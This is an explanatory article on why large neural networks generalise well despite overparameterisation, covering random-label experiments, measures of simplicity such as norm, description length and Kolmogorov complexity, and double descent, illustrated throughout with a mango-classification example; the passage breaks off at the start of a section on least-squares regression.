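# Do larger neural networks generalise better because they find simpler solutions?

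## Why is good generalisation by very large networks puzzling?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", by passing numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units. The output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs match the right answers on a collection of examples. The network *generalises* if it also gives right answers on inputs outside that collection. Modern networks often have many more weights than training examples, and statisticians long had good reason to think that such models would generalise badly. Yet many large networks generalise well, often better than smaller ones that fit the same examples equally well. One explanation is that training finds simpler solutions in larger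 networks.

### Thirty mangoes

In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use a simple example adapted from a textbook, the problem of telling good mangoes from bad by colour and softness. Colour runs from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown), and softness from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy). Each mango is a point in a square, and any rule for judging mangoes marks part of the square as "good". If a shopper has tasted thirty mangoes and labelled each one good or bad, those thirty labelled points are the training data.

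A network for this task takes in two numbers and outputs a prediction. Its weights determine the shading of the whole square, and this shading is the *learned function*. *Training error* is the share of the thirty tasted mangoes that fall in the wrong region. *Test error* is the same share for a fresh batch from the same market, and it estimates the error rate on all future mangoes.

A network *interpolates* when its training error is zero, even on examples with noisy labels. If the shopper had a cold one day and marked a good mango as bad, an interpolating network marks that mango as bad too. A network is *overparameterised* when it has more weights than it needs to reach zero training error.

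Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d measurements each. For thirty mangoes, each measured for colour and softness, that makes 62 weights. Two weights combine colour and softness into a single number, different for each mango, and the mangoes are ordered by that number. The network has one unit per mango, with a threshold just below that mango's number, so the unit outputs zero for every earlier mango. The first mango activates only the first unit, so the first output weight can be set to give its label exactly. The second mango activates the first two units, and the second output weight corrects whatever error remains. Repeating this for every mango takes thirty thresholds and thirty output weights. Only the output weights depend on the labels,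 so the network can fit labels chosen by coin toss as exactly as labels from tasting the mangoes.

### What a class of low capacity guarantees

The shopper can see the training error but wants to know the error on future mangoes. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the training error is a good guide to that future error. The conditions concern the whole class of functions from which training picks, particularly its *capacity*, which is how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data.

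The usual measure of capacity for yes-or-no tasks is the VC dimension (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight borders across the mango square have a VC dimension of three. They can split three points in every way if the points aren't in a row, but they can't separate the four corners of a square when each pair of opposite corners has its own label. Quadratic curves have a higher VC dimension, and polynomial borders of unlimited degree have an infinite one.

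The guarantee runs as follows. Choose a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. If the class has finite capacity, there is a sample size m, the same for every possible market, such that with probability at least 1 − δ every function in the class satisfies

|error on future mangoes − training error| ≤ ε.

The guarantee holds for every function in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training returns. It is tighter when the class has lower capacity. The theorem assumes that old and new mangoes are drawn independently from the same market, which nobody in this debate disputes.

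It works because straight borders can produce at most 872 of the 2³⁰ (a little over a billion) possible ways to label thirty mangoes. If the shopper had labelled the mangoes by tossing a coin, the chance that some straight line would fit all thirty would be below one in a million, so a line that does fit is strong evidence of a real pattern. The network with 62 weights can fit every possible set of labels, so its perfect fit is no evidence of a pattern.

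Too little capacity also causes errors. If the good mangoes sit in a patch in the middle of the square, every straight border does badly on old and new mangoes alike, which is called underfitting. As capacity increases, test error starts high, falls as the class comes to include borders shaped like the true one, then rises as the border begins to bend around the mangoes that the shopper mislabelled. Training error keeps falling to zero. The test curve is U-shaped, and *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) describes the search for the "sweet spot" at its bottom as the conventional wisdom of the field. The paper quotes a textbook's corollary that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data".

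Practitioners who still wanted a flexible class used *regularisation*, which changes the training procedure to discourage complicated solutions, typically by adding a penalty on large weights. The resulting border is simpler but puts a few of the old mangoes on the wrong side.

### The random-label experiment

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows why the success of large networks is puzzling. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They trained each network twice with the same settings, first on the true labels and then on a copy of the data in which they had replaced every label with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Nothing in the second data set could help a network classify new images, so its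 test error had to be near 90%, the error rate of guessing.

They used two convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across the whole picture, and two multilayer perceptrons, a plainer design in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The convolutional networks were small versions of Inception and Alexnet. They got the following errors with all explicit regularisation turned off.

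| Network | Weights | Weights per training image | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 33 | 0% | 14.25% | 0% | 90.22% |
| Alexnet (small) | 1,387,786 | 28 | 0% | 23.93% | 0.18% | 90.14% |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 35 | 0% | 47.61% | 0% | 89.52% |
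| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 24 | 0% | 49.49% | 0.66% | 89.39% |

The networks took only a small constant factor longer to fit random labels than true ones. They also fitted the training set when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with pure noise. When the researchers randomised only a fraction of the labels, training error was zero at every fraction and test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew, so the networks were learning from the remaining signal while also fitting the random labels. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without any tuning for that task.

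Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. The true-label columns also support this claim, since all four networks have perfect training scores but their test errors range from 14% to 49%. Zhang and colleagues write that all four generalise very well, which overstates how well the perceptrons do, though even they do far better than guessing.

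Regularisation helps large networks generalise, but they keep most of that ability without it. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with and without three regularisers: data augmentation (here, training on randomly cropped copies of the images), weight decay (a penalty on the sum of squared weights) and, on ImageNet only, dropout (silencing random units during training). On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. On ImageNet, test accuracy fell from 77.84% with all three regularisers to 59.80% with none, where random guessing would get 0.1%. Augmentation alone brought it back to 72.95%. Regularisers also don't reliably stop networks from fitting noise. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still fitted about 91% of the random labels, although Alexnet failed to converge on random labels when trained with weight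 decay.

### Why a small effective capacity is not the answer

An obvious reply is that the number of weights determines which functions a network could compute under some setting of those weights, but training may reach only a few of those functions. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), a republication of an earlier paper, calls the size of this reachable subset *effective capacity*. If the subset were small, the classical guarantee would apply to it, and the U-shaped curve could still be correct.

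The results with random labels rule this out. The guarantee holds for every possible source of data, including one whose labels are random. With such a source, test error is about 90% whichever function training returns, so if the gap between training and test error were small, training error would be nearly 90% too. Zhang and colleagues measured training errors between 0% and 0.66%. In the example of the shopper who tosses coins, even the best straight border gets almost half the mangoes wrong, given enough of them, because the set of straight borders is too small to fit the tosses. A procedure that fits random labels every time must be able to reach a very large set of functions.

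One of the theory's own measures has nearly the form of the experiment. The Rademacher complexity of a class H, on inputs x₁, …, xₙ, is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by coin toss and E is the average over tosses. It records how well the best function in the class matches random labels. A class that can match any labels scores 1, the maximum, and the resulting limit on the gap is then too loose to be of any use. Zhang and colleagues did not try every labelling, of course, so a score near 1 for their networks is an inference, but a hard one to resist.

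Sterkenburg and colleagues show that noise alone leads to the same conclusion by a shorter argument. Suppose that one mango label in ten cannot be predicted from colour and softness. The best possible rule then errs on 10% of future mangoes. An interpolating network has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its error on future mangoes is at least ten percentage points, however many mangoes it is trained on.

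None of this refutes the classical theorem. A guarantee over all possible data sources requires low capacity, but a class with high capacity may still do well on the sources that people actually meet. The experiment also does not rule out bounds that depend on the particular data. The puzzle extends beyond neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that a kernel method, an older technique that fits the training labels exactly by solving one system of linear equations, had a test error of only 1.2% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the CIFAR-10 pattern with a Gaussian process, another older method. He argues that frameworks in use for decades already accommodate the pattern, provided they consider which functions a method favours as well as how many it can reach.

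### Inductive bias and the proposed answer

Infinitely many shadings of the square fit all thirty mangoes, and some of them are wrong about nearly every mango still on the stall. Training produces just one of these shadings. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well.

A method can have such a bias because it excludes some functions altogether, as when the shopper considers only straight borders, or because it keeps every function available but favours some. Wilson illustrates the second kind with a curve built from powers of x up to the fifteenth. A penalty grows with the power, so the curve uses high powers only when they improve the fit enough to outweigh it. In his tests on three problems of varying complexity, this curve matched or outperformed both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-power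 curve at every sample size.

A preference for simplicity can also act in two different ways. Under regularisation, the border may run smoothly past the good mango that the shopper marked bad and fail to match its label, trading fit for simplicity. An interpolating network has to match that label, perhaps by drawing a tiny island around the mango, so simplicity can only break ties among borders that do so. With the regularisers off and training error at zero, tie-breaking is the only kind of preference left to explain good generalisation.

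Training can favour one perfect fit over others even if nobody designed it to. Suppose the shopper had recorded forty measurements per mango and used a weighted sum of them to predict quality. With forty weights and only thirty mangoes, infinitely many settings of the weights fit perfectly. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, corrects the weights after each example or small batch. If the weights start at zero, each correction adds a multiple of some mango's own measurements, so the weights always remain a combination of the thirty training examples. Only one such combination fits all the labels. Any other perfect fit adds a component that makes the weights larger without changing the thirty predictions. Training therefore ends at the perfect fit with the smallest *norm*, here the square root of the sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues give this argument for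 linear models, but it does not automatically apply to deep networks.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had already suggested that something similar happens there. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, and 32 hidden units were enough for zero training error. Adding more units could not improve the fit to the training data, but test error kept falling. They noted that most of the perfect fits available to a large network would overfit badly, so training must favour fits of low "complexity" in some sense, and extra units might allow fits of even lower complexity. Belkin and colleagues later used the same idea to explain *double descent*, in which test error falls a second time once models grow past the size needed to fit the training data perfectly.

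That explanation contains three claims:

1. Training prefers simple solutions among those that fit the data perfectly.
2. Larger models make simpler perfect fits available.
3. Simpler perfect fits generalise better.

Each of these claims could be false even if the others were true. The claim about availability looks the safest. A larger network of the same design can usually compute everything that a smaller one can, by setting the extra weights to zero, so its simplest perfect fit to the training data is at least as simple as the smaller network's. This assumes that "simple" describes the learned function, not the network. But the larger network's simplest fit may be no simpler, and if it is simpler, training still has to find it.

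The link from simplicity to generalisation is less secure. A classical theorem connects the capacity of a class of functions to generalisation, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no equivalent for the simplicity of a single function. In their first paper, Zhang and colleagues found that preprocessing the MNIST digits with a wavelet transform halved the test error of their kernel method, from 1.2% to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390. The solution with the smaller norm was therefore not the better predictor, although the two norms are not cleanly comparable because they belong to different representations of the images.

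## What can "simpler" mean for a trained network?

The norm is only one way to measure simplicity in those three claims. Researchers also count a network's parameters, measure how steeply its output changes, work out how many bits it takes to write the model down, and estimate what share of all weight settings would compute the same function. A network can be simple by one measure and complicated by another, so checking the claim that larger networks find simpler solutions requires specifying the measure.

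The measures also differ in what they describe. Some describe the weights, some describe the learned function, and one describes the *parameter–function map*, which is the rule that maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them.

| Measure | What it belongs to | Can it change while the learned function stays the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | The list of weights | Yes, by adding units that have no effect on the output |
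| Norm | The values of the weights | Yes, by rescaling weights so that the changes cancel |
| Smoothness, sensitivity | The learned function | No |
| Description length | A specification of the model in a stated code | Yes, by choosing another code or another specification |
| Kolmogorov complexity | The shortest program that computes the function | Only by changing the programming language |
| Share of weight settings | The parameter–function map | Yes, by changing the architecture or the odds of each setting |

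John Maxwell made a related complaint in a 2019 comment on *Inductive biases stick around*, a forum post arguing that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. He suggested that people stop using the word "simple" about machine learning for a while. He said they usually mean either smoothness or a short description, and he knew of no argument that the two go together.

### Parameter count and norm

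We can infer little about the function a network computes from its parameter count, since a large network's extra weights may all be zero. The count also doesn't measure how much information each parameter holds. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves sin(ax), a family with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

Suppose the shopper judges mangoes by softness x alone, and calls a mango good when sin(ax) is above zero. Three mangoes have softness 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and their labels are good, bad and good. Setting a = 101π fits them, because ax is then 10.1π, 1.01π and 0.101π, and the sine is positive, negative and positive. Any other labels can be fitted by setting a to π times a whole number that ends in 1. Before that 1, the number has one digit for each mango, 0 for good and 1 for bad, in order from the firmest mango to the softest. A fourth mango at 0.0001 takes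 one more digit, and mangoes can be added this way without limit. The method needs mangoes at these particular softness values, but the VC dimension is infinite if, for every size, at least one set of mangoes can be fitted whatever its labels. With thirty mangoes the rule still has one parameter, a, but the digits of a/π encode all thirty labels.

The norm does depend on the values of the weights, but many weight settings with different norms compute the same function. Most modern networks use rectified units, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Multiplying the weights going into such a unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out of it by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. If the unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight, both equal to 1, this changes them to 10 and 0.1 and raises their norm from about 1.4 to about 10.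 One remedy is to give each function the smallest norm among all the weight settings that compute it. This measures the function, but only relative to one architecture.

### Smoothness

Smoothness belongs to the function, whatever weights produce it. The strictest common version is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs x and x′. It records the steepest change anywhere. Sensitivity is a gentler relative, usually an average of how much the output moves when the inputs that people actually meet change slightly. A yes-or-no verdict always jumps at the border, so researchers apply these measures to the score behind the verdict, such as the probability that a mango is good.

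Even smoothness depends on how we choose to measure it. If the shopper records softness from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, every slope in that direction becomes a hundred times gentler while the slopes in colour stay the same. This can change which of two functions is smoother. Mikhail Belkin, whom Sterkenburg and colleagues quote, proposes as a guiding principle that a learner should select the smoothest function that fits the data perfectly, "according to some notion of functional smoothness". This wording leaves the notion open, but once researchers fix a measure, they can apply it directly to trained networks.

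### Short descriptions of rough functions, and long ones of smooth functions

A rule can be short to state and still change rapidly with its input. One example is the rule that a mango is good if the third decimal of its softness is even. If softness runs from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), the rule's graph is a square wave with a thousand bands, and two mangoes whose softness differs by 0.001 get opposite labels.

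Conversely, a score can be smooth but have no short description. One example is the sum of a hundred waves, each with at most five crests across the mango square. Each wave gets a random three-digit height, and the heights are then scaled to total at most 1. Changing softness by 0.001 moves this score by at most about 0.03, so the function is smooth. But the heights contain three hundred random digits, or about 1,000 bits, and almost no list of random digits has a description much shorter than itself.

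Maxwell's own example of a smooth function with a long description was a random walk, the path of a point that steps up or down at each moment on the toss of a coin. Its description is long, at one bit per step, but the path is jagged, and taking smaller and more frequent steps only adds more corners. The slow waves are a better example because they are smooth and still have a long description.

He also compared shrinking weights with rounding them, two things that engineers do. In a network with one hidden layer of rectified units and no constant terms, halving every weight halves each hidden unit's output, and the output weights halve it again, so the score and all its slopes fall to a quarter. This makes the function smoother but its description no shorter, because the usual 32-bit format stores a number as digits and an exponent, and halving only lowers the exponent by one. Rounding does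 shorten the description. If all the weights lie between −1 and 1 and an engineer rounds each to one of sixteen evenly spaced values, each weight needs only 4 bits, and the file shrinks to an eighth of its size. But rounding makes some slopes steeper and others gentler, with no bias towards gentler ones.

These are changes to a network that has finished training. A penalty on large weights during training can also change which function the network learns, and experiments are then needed to find out whether that function has a shorter description.

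### The two-part code

A description length needs a code, and the standard way to set one up is to imagine sending a message. The shopper wants to send the thirty labels to a friend who already knows the colour and softness of every mango. Sending the labels one by one takes 30 bits. The alternative is to send a rule first, and then whatever the friend needs to correct the rule's mistakes. The total is

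L(model) + Σ −log₂ p(label),

where L(model) is the number of bits for the rule in a code that both agreed on beforehand, and p(label) is the probability that the rule gave to the true label. A label that the rule thought certain costs nothing, one it thought a toss-up costs 1 bit, and one it thought very unlikely costs many. This is the two-part code, and the *minimum description length* principle recommends the model that makes the total smallest.

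Suppose a straight border classifies 27 of the 30 mangoes correctly, and the shopper assigns 90% confidence to each prediction. A straight border can produce at most 872 labellings, so 10 bits are enough to specify one. Encoding the true labels then takes 0.15 bits for each correct prediction and 3.3 bits for each mistake, or about 14 bits altogether. The total is 24 bits, 6 fewer than sending the labels without a model.

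The network with 62 weights fits all thirty labels, so the second part of its message needs no bits. At 32 bits per weight, the first part needs 1,984 bits, far too many for a message about thirty labels. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) make the same calculation for a network with a million weights. Those weights take 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as it takes to send all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels without a model.

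The code is at fault, because the friend could rebuild the 62-weight network from the thirty labels and the recipe for constructing it. A good code would therefore need 30 bits plus the length of the recipe. A model counts as simple in this framework if it has at least one short encoding, and the raw file is seldom one. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how much learnable structure a data set contains, warns that the storage size of the weights can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially for large models trained on little data.

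The two-part code can favour a model with a longer description. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, point out that describing the model takes a fixed number of bits, while encoding the labels takes more bits with every example. Suppose a straight border takes 10 bits to describe and misclassifies 10% of mangoes, and a curved one takes 40 bits and misclassifies 2%. If each model's confidence matches its accuracy, the labels take 0.47 bits per mango with the straight border and 0.14 with the curved one. For thirty mangoes, the straight border gives the shorter message, at 24 bits against 44. Past about ninety mangoes, the curved border gives the shorter message, because its better predictions save more bits than its longer description adds.

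Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch in the same way. The networks had to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. In one version, the digit's colour was a less reliable clue that took few bits to learn. In another, a small watermark was a reliable clue that took many bits to learn. They estimated how many bits each clue would require and calculated the amount of data at which the shortest message would switch from one clue to another. They then trained networks on data sets of different sizes. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Each candidate model in the calculation used a single kind of clue, whereas the networks moved gradually from one to another, and the images were partly artificial. Still, the result suggests that a network's preference for simple functions can depend on how much data it has.

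Any model that fits every label with near certainty can encode the labels in close to zero bits. The code can then distinguish such models only by the length of their descriptions, so the choice of code for the model matters even more.

### Prequential coding

Blier and Ollivier use a code that doesn't include the weights. The statistician Philip Dawid introduced the idea in 1984 and called it *prequential*, short for "predictive sequential". The shopper and the friend start with identical untrained networks and agree on every detail of training, including the seed that fixes the random choices. The shopper sends the first few labels using the untrained network's predictions. Both then train their networks on those labels, and the shopper sends the next few using the improved predictions. After the last batch, the friend has all the labels and can train the same final network as the shopper.

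The friend now holds both the data and the model, so the message must somehow have contained both. If the friend had owned the final network from the start, the labels would have cost less. Blier and Ollivier suggest reading the difference as the information that the trained weights contain about the data:

description length of the model ≈ cost of the labels while learning − cost of the labels under the final network.

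Here is an invented example with the thirty mangoes in three batches of ten. All figures are in bits.

| Learner | First ten labels | Next ten | Last ten | Total while learning | All thirty under the final network | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 17 |
| Slow | 10 | 9 | 7 | 26 | 3 | 23 |

Both learners start by guessing, which takes 1 bit per label. After ten mangoes, the fast learner can send the next ten labels in 6 bits, while the slow one needs 9. The fast learner's final model therefore gets the shorter description. In this sense, as Marty and colleagues put it, a simple model is one that a network learns quickly.

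The two learners could learn the same function and still get different description lengths, because description length also depends on the learning procedure and the data set. That makes it awkward evidence for the claim that large networks generalise well because their solutions are simple. A network gets a short description by predicting new labels well after seeing a few, so the description length already reflects how well the network generalises.

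The result also depends on which labels the final network is used to encode. Suppose the shopper labels the thirty mangoes by tossing a coin. No learner can predict the tosses, so encoding them while it learns takes about 30 bits or more. A network that has memorised them can encode them in almost no bits, so the formula gives a description length of at least 30 bits, which is right for a model that stores thirty tosses. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that another recent measure, from *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), subtracts the bits needed to encode test labels instead. New tosses take about as many bits as the old ones did, so the difference is close to zero. That is also a sensible result, because this second measure captures how much the network has learned that helps with future mangoes.

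The argument that the extra bits describe the model is informal, since every bit of the message encodes a label. Yang and colleagues prove a version of it. They consider running the same training procedure on the same inputs with other labels the data source might have produced. This gives each possible final setting of the weights a probability. They show that, on average, the number of extra bits is at least the description length of the weights under those probabilities.

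The proof assumes that the final network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as would an observer who inferred the labels from the inputs, the final weights and the training procedure. This condition fails for networks that fit their training data poorly, and the group's experiments gave negative description lengths for three such networks. It can also fail when a network memorises so strongly that its weights nearly reveal the labels, so the theorem may not cover networks trained on random labels. Yang and colleagues cannot check the condition directly for real networks.

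*From Entropy to Epiplexity* also calls the prequential estimate heuristic and offers a rigorous alternative called requential coding. In requential coding, a "student" network learns from artificial data that a "teacher" network generates, and the student's description length is the accumulated gap between their predictions. The prequential estimate is typically larger than the requential one, but the two correlate well across the paper's data sets.

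### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of language

All these lengths depend on the choice of code. Kolmogorov complexity is an attempt to remove that choice. It is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that produces the object. For a learned function, the program must give the same output as the function on every input.

A trained network's Kolmogorov complexity barely depends on its parameter count. A program containing the training code, random seed and training data can rerun the training and produce every weight, so even a huge network's complexity is at most about the length of that program. *Inductive biases stick around* supposes that larger models have higher Kolmogorov complexity because their weights contain a lot of noise. That would be so if the noise were truly random, but software usually generates it from a short seed.

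Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that a hypothesis can be short in one encoding and long in another. The rule about the third decimal takes one line in an ordinary programming language. But in a network with one hidden layer of rectified units, each unit can add only one bend to the score as softness increases, so a thousand bands take about a thousand units. Another commenter on the forum post points out that a program can use a loop to repeat a step many times without getting longer, whereas a plain multilayer perceptron uses each weight only once per input, so it needs separate weights for every repetition.

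The *invariance theorem*, which dates from the 1960s, limits how far two languages can disagree. Let A and B be general-purpose languages, each able to express any computation. Someone can write an interpreter for B in language A. Putting that interpreter in front of any B program turns it into an A program, so for every object x

K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of the interpreter and does not depend on x. The same holds the other way round, with an interpreter for A written in B. The two complexities therefore never differ by more than a constant, however long the object is.

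The constant in the invariance theorem can be large. Interpreters for practical languages can take millions of bits, though minimal ones are much shorter. If two functions have complexities of 200 and 300 bits in one language, another language can reverse their order, and it is easy to design one that does by giving the longer function a one-letter command. The theorem is informative when the lengths differ by far more than the constant. It covers only shortest programs in general-purpose languages, so it doesn't apply to the size of a file of 32-bit weights or the length of a prequential code.

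Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general either. Gregory Chaitin proved that any formal system of mathematics has a limit above which it cannot prove the complexity of any particular object, even though nearly all objects exceed that limit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* reports that the limit is often no more than a few thousand bits on typical machines. Researchers can show that a network has a short description by producing one, but they cannot prove that a particular large network has no description shorter than, say, a million bits.

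No description language can make everything short to describe, because there are too few short descriptions, as Blier and Ollivier explain. Thirty coin tosses can fall in 2³⁰ ways, but there are fewer than 2²⁰ descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Any code fixed before the tosses therefore has less than a one in a thousand chance of being able to describe them in under 20 bits.

### The share of weight settings

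The parameter–function map supplies a language of the network's own. Imagine setting the weights at random and asking how often each function turns up. A function that many settings compute has a large share of the weight space, and its description length is

−log₂(share).

Information theory justifies calling this a length. Yang and colleagues recall that Kraft's inequality implies that any probability distribution over objects yields a code in which an object of probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits. The shopper and the friend could build such a code from a shared list of random weight settings. To send a function, the shopper gives the position of the first setting on the list that computes it. A function with a share of one in a thousand turns up after about a thousand entries, and writing down a position of that size takes about 10 bits.

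A tiny network shows how this works. Suppose the shopper only notes whether a mango is soft and whether it is brown, as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A single unit calls the mango good when

w₁ · soft + w₂ · brown + b > 0,

and each of w₁, w₂ and b can be −1, 0 or 1. There are 27 settings, and checking them all gives these shares:

| Rule | Settings out of 27 | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| No mango is good | 12 | 1.2 bits |
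| Every mango is good | 4 | 2.8 bits |
| Good if soft and brown | 1 | 4.8 bits |
| Good if soft or brown, but not both | 0 | Infinite |

Ten other rules have one setting each. The two constant rules are the shortest, as one might hope, but the list also reflects quirks of the unit. "No mango is good" is shorter than "every mango is good" only because a total of exactly zero counts as bad. No setting gives "good unless both soft and brown", although the unit can compute the opposite rule. Changing the permitted weights or adding a second layer would change the list.

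The example also shows why more weights need not mean a longer description. Naming one of the 27 settings takes 4.8 bits. Twelve of them give the rule that no mango is good, and not having to specify which of the twelve saves 3.6 bits, so describing the rule takes only 1.2. Adding a fourth weight that has no effect on the verdict raises the number of settings to 81, and naming one then takes 6.3 bits. But 36 of the 81 give the same rule, so its share is unchanged and describing it still takes 1.2 bits. The extra weights of a real network do affect its output, so the share of settings that give a particular rule may rise or fall as the network grows.

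When weights vary continuously, the share of weight settings that produce a given function depends on how one draws the weights, usually from the distribution used to initialise training. A large share doesn't guarantee that training will find the function, because training adjusts one starting set of weights to fit the data rather than picking settings at random. Sampling experiments can check how closely the results of training match those of random sampling.

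Researchers do not yet know which of these measures, if any, training makes small. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list this among ten open directions for research in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, a survey of the field. They ask whether deep networks broadly minimise some precise notion of complexity among the functions that fit well, and if so, whether it is Kolmogorov complexity, circuit complexity (roughly, the number of elementary operations a function needs), weight norm or something else. They write that researchers have so far identified the bias precisely only in highly specific settings. One such setting is the linear model that starts with all its weights at zero and ends at the smallest norm.

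## What is double descent, and what causes it?

Researchers understand *double descent* best in the linear model whose training ends at the smallest-norm solution. In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak and then falls again. The peak lies near the *interpolation threshold*, the size at which the model can first fit every training example. The fall and rise before the threshold form the textbook U-shaped curve. Belkin and colleagues attribute the second fall to simpler solutions, but another explanation does not involve simplicity.

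### Peaks over model size, training time and amount of data

Belkin and colleagues named the pattern double descent. In their cleanest experiment, each network had one hidden layer whose incoming weights stayed at their random starting values, and they trained only the output weights. That leaves one adjustable weight per hidden unit for each of the ten digit classes. They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, so the threshold lay at 10,000 hidden units. As they added units, test error followed a U-shaped curve and then climbed steeply. At the threshold, the network could not classify new digits. With more units, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. They found the same pattern on small photographs, house numbers, recorded speech and newsgroup posts.

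Belkin and colleagues also trained all the weights of networks with one hidden layer, on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked when the network had about fifty hidden units, and so about 40,000 weights, which is the number of images times the number of classes. The peak is narrow, so a researcher who tries only a few sizes can easily miss it. By the same arithmetic, they estimated that a network might need about a billion weights to fit ImageNet perfectly. That looks too high for convolutional networks, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had far fewer and fitted nearly all of ImageNet with randomised labels.

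In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues looked for the peak in modern networks. They trained ResNet18s (18-layer convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers) and plainer five-layer convolutional networks to classify images, and transformers to translate sentences. They varied the width of the layers and trained each network for a long, fixed time. In some runs, they gave a share of the training images random wrong labels, which stayed the same throughout training. The table gives their main results. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

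| Training data | Network | Wrong labels added | Peak as the network grows | Peak as training lengthens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | None | No, a plateau | No |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer | None | No | No |
| CIFAR-10 | Five-layer | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | None | Yes | No |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet18 | 10% or 20% | Yes | Yes |
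| CIFAR-100 | Five-layer | None | Yes | No |
| Sentence pairs | Transformer | None | Yes | No |

The group trained the five-layer networks in the table with stochastic gradient descent. When it switched to Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight, and left out data augmentation, a peak appeared on CIFAR-10 even with clean labels.

The last column shows a second form of double descent, in which the network stays the same size and only the training time changes. With wrong labels in the data, the test error of a large network fell, rose as the network came close to fitting all the training data, and fell again if training continued. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose, so it was best to stop early. For a small network that never came close to a perfect fit, test error kept falling. In these experiments,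 the peak over training time appeared only when the researchers had added wrong labels.

In the third form, training on more data can make a network worse. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers on 4,000 and on 18,000 sentence pairs. The larger set generally gave lower test error, but fitting it takes a larger network, so the peak in test error moved to larger sizes. Some networks that were well past the threshold with 4,000 pairs were close to it with 18,000, and they translated new sentences worse when trained on the larger set.

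Adding wrong labels, adding examples and augmenting the images all make a training set harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards larger networks. This is good evidence that the threshold has something to do with the peak. To cover all three forms, the group defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with close to zero training error. Training for longer or using a wider network raises this number. They hypothesised that raising it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of examples actually used, but may lower or raise test error when the two are about equal.

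The hypothesis is imprecise because Nakkiran and colleagues chose 10% as their tolerance for "close to zero" by rule of thumb, and they do not know what determines the width of the zone around the threshold. They can therefore say where a peak may occur, but not whether one will. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) finds that label noise strengthens the peak and moves it to larger models, and concludes that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning.

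Physicists and statisticians had seen such peaks decades earlier. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) recounts that Vallet and colleagues found one in 1989 with smallest-norm linear regression on artificial data, and that Opper and colleagues published the first theoretical results in 1990. In 2000 Duin plotted curves on real data that look much like those of Belkin and colleagues. Some of the older methods have no peak, including the linear support vector machine, which chooses the straight border with the widest gap between the classes. Wilson plots double descent for a ResNet-18 next to the same shape for a linear model to argue that the phenomenon is not unique to deep learning.

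### The peak in least-squares regression

Suppose the shopper now wants to predict a numerical sweetness score as a weighted sum of several measurements. With fewer measurements than mangoes, least squares chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the training mangoes. With more measurements than mangoes, gradient descent starting from zero weights again ends at the smallest-norm weights that fit the training mangoes perfectly.

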